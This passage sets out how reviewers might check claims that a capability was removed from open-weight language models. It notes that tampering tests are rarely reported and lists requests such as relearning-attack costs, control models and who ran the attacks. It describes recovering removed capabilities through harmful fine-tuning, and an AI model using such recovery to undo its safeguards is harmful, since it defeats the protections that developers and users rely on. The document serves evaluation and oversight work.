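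Developers also often leave out how much effort it takes to recover a removed capability. Casper and colleagues found that the technical reports for most leading open-weight models included no tampering tests. They knew of only one such model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported the results of harmful fine-tuning before release. They warn that without common tests, developers have an incentive to add superficial safeguards that look good in an evaluation.

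A reviewer could ask for the following:

1. The goal as the developer wrote it before testing, with the highest acceptable score and the attacker's budget.
2. General scores for the original and altered models before any fine-tuning, on at least two kinds of test, with the share of refusals and unusable answers.
3. Separate scores for the nearest legitimate subjects, in order of distance and in one question format.
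4. Learning curves for both models on several harmless tasks, including one beside the removed subject, and the score on the removed capability after each task.
5. The cheapest successful recovery in tokens, computation and money, along with the model's general score afterwards and the number of settings the testers tried.
6. The result of the same attack on a control model, and every model's score before the attack.
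7. The name of whoever ran the relearning tests, and whether they chose the attacks themselves after the developer had finished the model.

The public version of the fifth item can give outcomes and costs without the settings that produced them.
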